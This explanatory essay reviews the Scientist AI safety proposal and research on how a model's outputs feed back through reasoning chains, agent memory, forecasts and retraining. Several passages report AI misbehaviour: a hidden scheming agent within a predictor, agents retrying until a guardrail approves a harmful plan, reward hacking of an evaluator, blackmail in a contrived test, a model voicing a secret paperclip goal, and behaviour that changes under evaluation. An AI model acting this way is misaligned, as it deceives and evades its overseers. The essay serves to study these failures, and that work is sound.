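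But evidence can make up for a longer description. Ten independent observations that are each twice as likely under the longer theory cancel a ten-bit penalty. Theories that include ordinary agents should overcome the penalty this way, since human data is hard to explain without agents. The description-length argument therefore counts against a hidden goal that explains nothing, but it doesn't determine how much weight agents in general will have.

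A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised another problem. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well and each answer all our questions consistently, so a very capable system could perhaps choose between them without our noticing. The ideal posterior leaves no room for that choice because it is a weighted average of all the models, and training penalises relying on just one. But a real network might never find some of the models. The 2025 paper compares searching for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accepts that training could miss some.

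### What a question can bring with it

A question can also favour a character without any loop. If x states that an assistant has lied in its last nine replies, the Predictor should give a high probability to a lie in the tenth. This is selection, as when a stage direction describes Ben as resentful, and it happens even though the Predictor does not retain the question afterwards.

The 2025 proposal considers a less obvious case, in which a hidden agent works out its situation from details in the question instead of remembering it. One safeguard is to avoid mentioning the AI in the question. If that isn't possible, x can include the condition that the AI is cut off from the world, so that the Predictor describes what would happen if its answers had no effect.

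If such a stipulation x is impossible given the dataset, the posterior is undefined, as it was for the model that found a frog it had ruled out. Every answer then fits the training objective equally well, so a hidden preference could determine the answer without any penalty. The proposal is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

### The same errors in separate answers

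A network with no memory between queries can still repeat a mistake, because it uses the same weights for every query. A flaw from training can therefore bias thousands of unrelated answers in the same direction, which is the closest such a system comes to having a persistent character.

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns errors of this kind. The system withholds any answer whose release the Predictor rates as too risky. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if the answers that still get through would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem is

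chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the result is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

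The argument for expecting a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In one example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the chance of one Predictor making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This number is so small because it assumes the errors are independent. The paper offers it only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Suppose that one trained Predictor in a million rates anything in a soothing tone as harmless, and that the chatbot always uses that tone. The chance of all 10,000 errors is then at least one in a million, and it would be no lower if the harm required a million errors. Bengio and colleagues count this kind of systematic flaw as dangerous, but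 they argue that flaws that happen to contribute to a particular harm should be rare, and that nothing in training favours them.

Such a flaw could arise from a change in how the network interprets statements. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, and replied that the meaning of unobserved statements might drift away from the meaning of their words. If "harmless" came to mean something like "unlikely to upset the reader", every answer about harm would be wrong in a similar way. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the Predictor interprets statements as an ordinary language model does.

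The guarantee also covers only a single Predictor. The paper leaves open whether it would hold when several Predictors interact or when someone builds an agent on top of one. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The separate arguments that the Predictor will be accurate apply only in the limit, as data and computation grow.

### An ordinary language model asked for one token

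Ordinary language models can also answer in one step. You can ask a model whether a statement is true and read the probability that the next token is "Yes". No sampled token influences that probability, so there is no feedback loop within the answer. This can help a chatbot considerably, as it did when Llama-3.1-8B answered commonsense questions once instead of repeatedly.

The Predictor's probability is meant to measure how likely a claim is to be true, rather than how likely people are to say it. Suppose the evidence gives a folk remedy a 5% chance of working, but 40% of the people who discuss it online say that it works. A language model trained to continue those discussions should give "Yes" a probability of about 40%. The Predictor should give 5% and find another explanation for why people say the remedy works. Bengio made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours about the flat Earth. The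 interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed that they do when they aren't playing a believer, and said that prejudices shared by most people were a better example.

A single token can also fully express a character's preferences. In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast already favored the harmless outcome before the model had written the result. Removing the loop from such a model would stop the preference from growing over a conversation but would not reduce its initial strength.

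The LessWrong commenter used comparisons like this to argue that the 2025 paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and systems that only answer questions. In the commenter's view, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its ratings as moves, and a language model also only predicts tokens. Someone who said that the paper represented Bengio's views more than their own replied by basing the distinction on training rather than outputs. On this view, a dangerous agent becomes more likely the more training depends on outcomes in the world, the further in the future those outcomes lie, and the more tightly the system interacts with the world. Training on a company's share price over several years would be at one extreme and training only on a system's direct outputs at the other, with today's chatbots in between.

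A chatbot's "Yes" and the Predictor's 5% are both numbers from a network, but the reply seems right that they differ because post-training rewarded the chatbot for pleasing the people who rated its replies. The reply also treats safety as a matter of degree, which is a weaker claim than that the Predictor isn't an agent at all. LawZero's own non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, similarly describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. It proposes limiting the goals and the means while increasing the intelligence.

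Answering in one pass also reduces accuracy. Without reasoning steps, the models that classified invented proteins fell far short of an ideal Bayesian agent. The Predictor would have a different training objective, but it would still be a neural network with limited computation per pass.

### Plans for a first test

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It sets out what converting text into records must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Several of its assumptions need testing on a real system. One is that a network whose training examples of plain facts come mainly from mathematics and science can use the same form of statement to answer questions about psychology or politics.

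In the April interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run. The first would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on the Scientist AI objective and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The second would continue training a large existing model with the new objective, to see whether deception falls as the training goes on. This would cost much less than training a new model of that size, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to a Predictor trained from scratch. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, so it would have personas before the new training began.

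LawZero had already run into a problem with measuring ability. Bengio said that most open models scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore be weak evidence that honesty reduces ability, unless the researchers compared the model with a copy given an equal amount of ordinary training.

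## How the feedback returns through reasoning steps and agent scaffolds

A Predictor that answers each question in a single pass can't build on its own output. But a hard question may need intermediate steps, and a long task needs a *scaffold*, which is ordinary code that determines what to ask the model and what to do with its answers. Both can put the Predictor's output back into its input. The Predictor remains stateless because the memory is in the question or the code.

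### Chains of sampled statements

The 2026 design already contains one such loop. For hard questions, Bengio and colleagues add a second trained component, the *Explainer*, which proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor gives each statement a probability of being true. The system then randomly draws "true" or "false" according to that probability and adds the result to the question before continuing. This can help when, for example, a theorem looks doubtful at first but may seem much more likely once the main steps of a proof are written out.

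Suppose someone asks whether tomorrow's first train will be late, and the Explainer proposes the statement "It will snow tonight". The Predictor gives snow a probability of 30%. It gives a late train 80% if it snows and 10% if it doesn't. A chain that draws snow therefore answers 80%, and a chain that draws no snow answers 10%. Both answers are too confident, because nobody knows yet whether it will snow. The law of total probability weights the two cases:

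P(late) = P(snow) · P(late | snow) + P(no snow) · P(late | no snow)

This gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Since 30% of chains draw snow, the average over many chains approaches the same 31%. Longer chains work the same way. An early draw changes the probabilities of later statements and can commit the rest of the chain to one story about the world, much as Ben's first reply can commit a script to a grudging Ben. But averaging over many chains cancels out these commitments, for the same reason that ideal sampling favours no character.

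With only a few chains, they may not cancel. Four chains have a 24% chance of never drawing snow, in which case the answer is 10%. This matters most for unlikely but serious possibilities. In an earlier example, a hypothesis about a scheming agent had a weight of 1% and raised the estimated chance of harm from 2% to about 3%. If 20 chains each draw whether that hypothesis is true, there is an 82% chance that they all draw "false" and the estimate falls back to 2%. For a single statement, the code could work out both cases and weight them exactly. But 20 statements have more than a million combinations of true and false, so the design samples a few of them.

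Averaging also can't fix inconsistent probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a real Predictor's probabilities will never be perfectly consistent. Suppose the Predictor answers 31% in one pass, but gives 90% with snow and 20% without when asked about each case. Running more chains then brings their average closer to 41%, not 31%. The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, and the reasoned answer may be the better one, as it was for the models that classified invented proteins.

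If the probabilities were consistent, every choice of statements would lead to the same average, so it wouldn't matter which ones the Explainer proposed. When they aren't, the choice can change the answer. If statements about snow lead to 41% and statements about staff shortages lead to 25%, an Explainer that always brings up snow will make the trains look less reliable. The bias is larger if the code skips the draw and treats each proposed statement as true. Suppose snow is the more vivid explanation and comes up in 60% of chains. The average is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. An ordinary reasoning model is closer to this second case. It writes an assumption, continues from it, and usually answers after a single chain, so there is nothing to average.

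Bengio and colleagues also see the Explainer as a safeguard, because the system can show its statements to the person who asked. When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. They argue that if the Predictor were explaining its data through a hidden agent, the agent should appear in some of the chains. They concede that this works only for what the network can put into words. A reader who sees one chain sees only one draw, so a scheming agent with a weight of 1% would usually be marked "false".

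### Rebuilding a text generator

Code outside the Predictor can create a more familiar loop by using the Predictor's answers as next-token probabilities. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility to argue that their design would keep a language model's abilities, but they haven't tested it on a trained system.

To continue a script that begins "I suppose", the code could ask the Predictor for the probability that the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary, draw yes or no with that probability, and then keep halving what remains. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, 17 questions are enough to pick one. The code appends that token to the script and starts again. Chatbots use the same cycle of predicting, sampling and appending. The Predictor's lack of memory makes no difference, because an ordinary language model also gets all its information about a conversation from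 the context.

The weights on possible authors now move as they would in any generator. But with the Predictor, unlike a plain generator, the question can specify where the words came from. If the question attributes "I suppose" to a playwright, the Predictor will treat a random draw as evidence about the playwright. Specifying that code drew the words at random prevents this, because they are then no evidence about any author, but nothing then leads the Predictor to continue them in a consistent voice. Coherent fiction therefore requires attributing the words to the playwright, as a hypothetical. That is harmless as long as nobody uses the same question to learn about the real world.

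A scaffold can obtain actions in a similar way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. If the scaffold repeatedly carries out the chosen action and adds the result to the next question, the whole system is an agent. The Predictor's input then contains both real observations and its own output, so it matters how the scaffold labels each.

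### Stored answers

The feedback can return if the scaffold saves an answer and uses it again, even if it never generates a sentence. Suppose an agent processes invoices from a supplier who is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful supplier gets 90% of invoices right, and a careless one gets 30% right. When the scaffold queries it about the first invoice, the Predictor gives a 60% probability that the invoice is right, which is the average of the two rates.

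The scaffold's database can store only "right" or "wrong", so the code records that invoice 1 is right and includes this record in the next question. A right invoice is three times as likely from a careful supplier as from a careless one, so the probability that the supplier is careful rises to 75%. The Predictor then gives a 75% probability that the second invoice is right, and the code records "right" again. After three invoices, none of which anyone has opened, the system's probability that the supplier is careful is 96%.

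| What the scaffold records | Careful supplier after one answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" whenever the answer is above 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| "Right" or "wrong", drawn with the Predictor's probability | 0.75 or 0.125, averaging 0.50 | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |
| The answer, as the system's own output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rounding every answer to the nearer extreme has the same effect as sampling at a temperature near zero. It always favours the hypothesis that gives the more probable answer an even higher probability.

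Drawing the record at random removes this bias. The code records "wrong" 40% of the time, and that record lowers the weight on the supplier being careful to 0.125, so the average weight stays at 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. But after enough invoices, the weight in any single run will be close to 1 or close to 0, still without any evidence about the supplier.

The weight stays at 0.5 in every run only if the record describes what the system did, for example "the system estimated 60% for invoice 1". The system would have made that estimate for either kind of supplier, so the record is equally likely under both hypotheses and leaves the weight unchanged.

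False records are also hard to undo. After ten rounded answers, the odds in favour of a careful supplier are 59,049 to 1. If someone then opens the invoices, each wrong one divides the odds by seven, so it takes six wrong invoices in a row to make "careless" the more likely hypothesis, whereas one would have been enough without the false records.

### What agents do with their own notes

Many current agents store conclusions in roughly this way. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to use an online service, gets no response several times and saves a note that the service has failed. The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but the note leads the agent to avoid it, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the note. Liao and colleagues call this *self-reinforcing error*. It is worse than the invoice example,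 where the real invoices were still available to open.

Their alternative saves several possible explanations, each with its own probability p. An observation that supports an explanation with strength Δ changes p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with a maximum of 0.99. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, the first observation raises p to 0.7 and a second one raises it to 0.82. This method had the best average results on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of household tasks in a text-based world. It avoids the harm done by rounding, because the agent can still see the alternatives. But the formula counts every observation as fresh support. If the agent's own earlier note counted as an observation, p would rise without any new data.

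Agents also write general rules for themselves, such as "check the kitchen first". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tests whether keeping these rules helps. In both versions of the agent, a model read records of earlier tasks and could write guidance for the current one. One version saved the guidance for later tasks, while the other discarded it after use and kept only the records. Discarding worked better in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it, and on a shopping benchmark the figures were 46.3% and 34.0%. When Llama-4-Scout saved the guidance, it did about as well on both benchmarks as a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points from discarding.

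Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted. The rule leads to bad actions, the code records them, and a model that later looks for lessons in the records derives the same rule again. Deleting the rule leaves those records in place. The evidence for this process is weaker than the evidence for discarding guidance. Earlier and later rules were associated, but the study doesn't show that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

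Repeated rewriting can degrade a model's memory even when everything that goes into it is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update a file of lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the same solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the difference came from how the model turned the solutions into lessons.

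The fall from 100% exaggerates the effect somewhat, because accuracy on puzzles chosen for a perfect score cannot rise. On a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs still fell from 58.5% without a memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. Newer models show a similar pattern when they manage their own memory files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with a higher score than it had without a memory.

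| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues found several causes. The models grouped unrelated puzzles together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a few repeated cases. Early lessons may also have shaped later rewrites, so that small mistakes grew. Only this last cause is feedback in the sense used here, and the experiment doesn't measure how much it contributed.

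Planted mistakes give more direct evidence that false notes last. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered facts in the memory of an agent that handled text and images. The agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points over the control, and 97% of its wrong answers cited the altered record. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered facts were still in memory. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this survival of a false claim through repeated rewriting *self-consistency bias*. As with the planted sums and failed attempts in earlier experiments, the agent hadn't made these mistakes itself, so the results show how long a mistake lasts but not how often agents make one.

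An agent can also overrate its own mistakes. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes work in which agents scored their own attempts without correct answers to learn from. They scored some failed attempts too highly and then reused them as examples. This resembles the first row of the invoice table, where a guess enters the records as a fact.

### Persona drift in long coding sessions

These experiments concern facts and skills, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, looked for changes of character in agents that write software. They collected 57 real sessions, took snapshots at various points, and asked a model questions with each snapshot as its context. They discarded the questions and answers after each test so that it couldn't affect the next. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a long session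 it might name Python and explain why.

The main comparison used one session with 1,242 user turns. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 on how closely they resembled the usual cautious assistant. As a control, each model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

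Most of the details point to an explanation other than a character building up over a long task, even though the drift looks like that. The session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so most of the 23 models were reading text from another company's model. Ding and colleagues note that they didn't test any model on a session it had written. Models respond differently to their own text, so the drift could be larger or smaller in that case.

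The timing also counts against a gradual build-up. Across the 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Sessions with their parts shuffled and sessions about unrelated work produced similar shifts. If a character's lines were gradually strengthening the character, the shift should have grown as the session got longer. It seems more likely that a context full of real coding work leads the model to speak more directly from the start. The comparison with filler text can't separate this from other effects of reading meaningful text, because the filler contains no work.

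Coding agents regularly run out of room in the context window, and their code then replaces much of the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Over 169 compactions, the average shift changed by only 0.03 points, even though compaction might be expected to remove a character that depended on earlier lines. So compaction either preserved whatever caused the shift or left enough other text to cause it again.

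The size of the shift is also uncertain. With the main judge, the shift averaged 0.165 points over all sessions, but when five judge models scored the answers, they disagreed even about the direction of the shift. They agreed more about which models shifted most. Counts of features such as hedging phrases, which need no judge, also showed a change in the main session. A short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without preferences brought nearly every model back to its usual answers. But the reminder almost dictates those answers, so this doesn't show that the cause of the shift was gone.

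### Forecasts that make themselves true

In the routes described so far, a model's answer returns to it through a context or a memory. The answer can also return through its effects on the world, as when a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues want a released forecast to stay correct after people have read it, but more than one forecast may meet this condition.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm. If a trusted system forecasts a chance of 30% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct, because the first keeps customers calm and the second starts the rush. Any other forecast would be wrong once released. For example, a forecast of 40% would lead to a 90% chance of failure.

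Whether the released forecast is 5% or 90%, the Predictor would give the same probability afterwards, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. The scaffold has to choose, and its choice may determine whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold's criteria to favour the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which here is 5%. The people who write the criteria therefore decide what the system aims for.

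The way the scaffold searches for a solution can accidentally determine which one it chooses. Suppose it starts with a guess, asks the Predictor what would happen if it released that number, and uses the answer as the next guess. It settles at 5% if it starts from 20%, and at 90% if it starts from 40%. The starting point therefore determines the solution, without anyone having applied a criterion. Checking every whole percentage from 0 to 100 would find both solutions and make the choice between them explicit.

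Some cases have many more solutions. In the paper's example of a number that moves up or down, any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. Other cases have no solution, such as the earlier election where voters prefer the underdog. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50% for the election, or release nothing.

### What the safeguards cover

Bengio and colleagues propose that a released prediction must count as an intervention, and that no signal may flow back through it into the Predictor's parameters or later predictions. They also propose that new documents must be labelled the same way as the training data before they enter a question, so text from outside becomes a record that somebody made a claim. If a scaffold applied this to its own notes, "invoice 1 is right" would become a record that the scaffold wrote those words. This label isn't enough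 by itself, because the note would still count as evidence if the Predictor treated the scaffold as an informed source that had opened the invoice. The record also has to show that the note came from the Predictor's own estimate.

The other main safeguard is the *guardrail*, which compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It checks one answer at a time, so small risks can add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that multiplies the odds of some harm by less than 1.1, and 100 answers each multiply them by 1.05. If the effects combine, the odds rise about 130-fold, and the chance of the harm could go from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.3%. A rebuilt text generator is an extreme case, because each answer contributes only one token and hardly any single token is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest a risk budget for a whole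 series of answers, but leave the details to later work. The guardrail can also consider past questions, which would help it detect accumulating risk.

An agent may also learn to get past the guardrail by trying again. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied an early form of this problem, where a model repeatedly revised its output to please an evaluator that only approximated what people wanted. The evaluator's scores could keep rising while the quality stalled or fell, even though nobody was training the model. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Retrying raises the chance of getting past any imperfect guardrail. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and an agent submits 1,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

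To address this, Bengio proposed in his interview with 80,000 Hours training the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm together, in one network. The developers could then keep the agent from optimising its plans in areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. Bengio described this agent as the next step of the research programme after the guardrail and expected similar guarantees to hold for it. However, the 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, which would still need independent verification and operational controls.

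## How the feedback returns when outputs become training data

Deleting an agent's memory removes a false note stored there, but if a developer has trained a network on that note, the training has changed the weights and can affect conversations in which the note never appears. *Self-training* means training a model, or its successor, on text or judgements that the model produced. Developers often do this deliberately, but they also do it by accident when they collect web text that earlier models wrote. A character could pass from one model to the next in this way, even though the two never share a context.

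### Learners who teach other learners

The theory of this loop comes from research on how languages change. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, a process known as *iterated learning*. Griffiths and Kalish's *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* shows that in a chain of ideal Bayesian learners with the same prior, the chance of finding a given language equals its prior probability in the long run, whatever the first speaker spoke. How fast this happens depends on how much each learner hears.

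Suppose each model in a chain writes as either a willing Ben or a grudging Ben, and the next model reads two of those replies before choosing which Ben to write as. A grudging Ben's replies are sour 60% of the time, and a willing Ben's are sour 10% of the time. Before reading the replies, every new model assigns a 20% probability to the grudging Ben.

| Sour replies out of two | Chance from a grudging Ben | Chance from a willing Ben | Posterior for grudging |
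|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 48% | 18% | 40% |
| 0 | 16% | 81% | 5% |

If each new model draws its Ben at random from this posterior and the first Ben is grudging, the next generation's Ben has a 52% probability of being grudging too. That probability falls to 33%, 25% and 22% over the following three generations, then settles at the prior of 20%. If each model learns from only one reply, the next generation's probability is 40% instead of 52%.

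A single model that reads its own text eventually settles on one version of Ben, because the evidence accumulates. In the chain, each new model starts again from the prior and reads only its predecessor's replies, so the chain keeps switching between versions. The grudging Ben appears in about one generation in five.

Now suppose each model picks the likelier Ben instead of drawing one at random. It picks the grudging Ben only after two sour replies. The grudging Ben then persists through the first step 36% of the time, but in the long run he appears in only 1.5% of generations. Picking the likeliest hypothesis exaggerates the prior's preference for a willing Ben. The size of the effect depends on how many replies each model learns from. With one reply instead of two, the long-run figure in this example happens to be exactly 20%.

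### Retraining on sharpened text

A real network doesn't have to converge on one character, because it learns how often each kind of text occurs. A perfect learner with unlimited text, sampled at a temperature of 1, would reproduce its predecessor's proportions. Sharpened sampling changes those proportions before the next model trains on the text.

Suppose a character writes 10% of the texts in a dataset, and each round of generating and retraining raises its odds to the power 1.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 27, a share of 3.6%, and the next round lowers the share to 0.7%. The result depends heavily on what else goes into the training data.

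| Round | Only the latest model's text | Half fresh human text each round | All earlier text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 9 | practically 0 | 5.7% | 2.0% |

When half of each round's text is fresh human text, the share settles near 5.7%, because the human text adds back as much of the character each round as the sharpening removes. If developers keep all the earlier text and add an equal batch of generated text each round, the share keeps falling slowly. By round 9, only a tenth of the pool is human text.

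A character can also vanish by chance. If 1% of texts are in its voice and the next model trains only on a random 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 are in that voice. In that case, the model has no example of the character to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its outputs.

Losses of this kind are central to *model collapse*, the degradation that Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 when models trained repeatedly on generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded that same year that collapse can be avoided by keeping real data alongside the synthetic data. By the arithmetic above, both were right about different conditions. Keeping the old text prevents a rare character from vanishing by chance in one round. It protects less against a steady bias, because the human text makes up a shrinking share of the pool.

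In more recent work, particular traits have so far mostly not grown in such loops. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roe and colleagues from the same year that followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning, starting from the base model again each round. The traits faded or held steady except in rare runs where one grew stronger, and in those runs the model's writing also got worse. Fading is roughly what iterated learning predicts when every generation starts from the same prior. However, a judge model scored the traits, so small changes are hard to interpret.

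### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting every text that shows a trait can fail to stop a model from learning it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait write material unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. They filtered the material and trained a "student" model on it. The student could still acquire the trait, an effect they named *subliminal learning*.

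Vo and colleagues extended this from one step to ten. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that favoured owls, had it continue 30,000 number sequences, and kept only the outputs made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, had that copy write the next set of numbers, and so on, so only the first model was fine-tuned on text containing the word "owl".

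When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first student, then by about a tenth of its value per generation, to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may be higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of the three starting models based on how much of their output passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher kept answering in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and left little data that could pass on the trait.

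The tenth students stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt. But their internal activity was still shifted, on every prompt, in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. Adding a tenth student's shift to the original model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt. A test based only on answers given under one system prompt can therefore miss a trait that is present in the weights.

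This effect occurs under fairly narrow conditions. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student had to share a starting model or already behave alike. Two later groups that Vo and colleagues cite found the effect reliably only with *low-rank* training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. One group considers the effect an artifact of that method, while the other considers low-rank training part of how the effect works. A third group passed a trait between different kinds of network using ordinary language instead of numbers, so a shared starting model may not always be necessary.

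Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar in a commercial model, Google's Gemini. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examines why filtering the example answers used to fine-tune Gemini worked so poorly. They traced two unwanted behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts and their answers left these behaviours in place, but having a different model answer the same prompts removed them. The new answers seem to have provided evidence against the behaviours that leaving out the old ones did not. A third trait, expressing negative emotion, depended less on which model wrote the answers. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carry the behaviours, and subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they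 consider.

### Texts about how AI systems behave

Text that describes AI systems can also shape a later model. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The paperclip-making machine is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how post-training would have rewarded that goal. The planted opening selected a character with a secret goal, and the specific goal apparently came from the pre-training text.

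Two experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss show that descriptions alone can change a model's behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that the model adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

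Both experiments used documents written for the purpose, all making the same claim about a named system. The web, by contrast, contains contradictory accounts of many AI systems, scattered among text on other subjects. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they reveal little about how much ordinary pre-training text affects a finished chatbot. Marks and colleagues nonetheless recommend adding stories with admirable AI characters to the training data.

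A model's output can reach a later model's training data through news articles. Newspapers printed Sydney's declarations of love, and a model trained on those articles may learn that AI chatbots sometimes talk like that. The new model would then give such a character more weight before it had written anything itself. Within the new model this is selection, but it is based on text an earlier model wrote.

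### Rewarding a model's own samples

In *reinforcement learning*, the model trains on its own text using a score for that text. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely.

This can fix some of the problems that come from imitation. The model practises on situations that its own actions led to, and real results correct its false beliefs about those actions, as they did in the padlock experiment. Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining on successful attempts leads to the best strategy in the simple games they consider. In their card game, the model at first makes the better opening, a diamond, in only a third of games. In three typical games, it opens one with a diamond and wins it, and opens two with a heart and wins one of them. Half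 of its wins begin with a diamond, so retraining on the wins raises the share of diamond openings to 50%. Further rounds raise it to 67%, 80% and 89%.

The odds of a diamond double each round because diamonds now win twice as often. But anything else common to the winning games would also become more frequent, even if it didn't help win them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Give each reply a score s for some trait, and let ω be the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the text of the reply, the change in its average level is

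ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance, which is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to gain probability. It is the *Price equation* without its second term. That term matters only when the trait score of the same reply can change, as it can when the trait is measured inside the network.

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to arithmetic questions. Twenty of them flatter the user, and 15 of those are correct, while 40 of the 80 plain replies are correct. The grader rewards only correctness. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct reply by 1.09 and of each wrong one by 0.89, the share of flattering replies rises from 20% to 20.8%. If training continued until all the wrong replies were gone, 15 of the remaining 55, or 27%, would be flattering. Flattery would then stop spreading, because the replies would no longer differ in reward. A real network could go beyond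 that limit by learning to flatter on new questions.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following nearly every wrong hint in the test. The equation accounted for this change closely, but apart from sampling error it has to hold, because calculating ω requires the model from after the update. It therefore measures selection rather than predicting it. Following the hints was also a sensible way for such a small model to earn reward, since a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. Training therefore strengthened the trait more because it produced correct answers than because it happened to accompany them.

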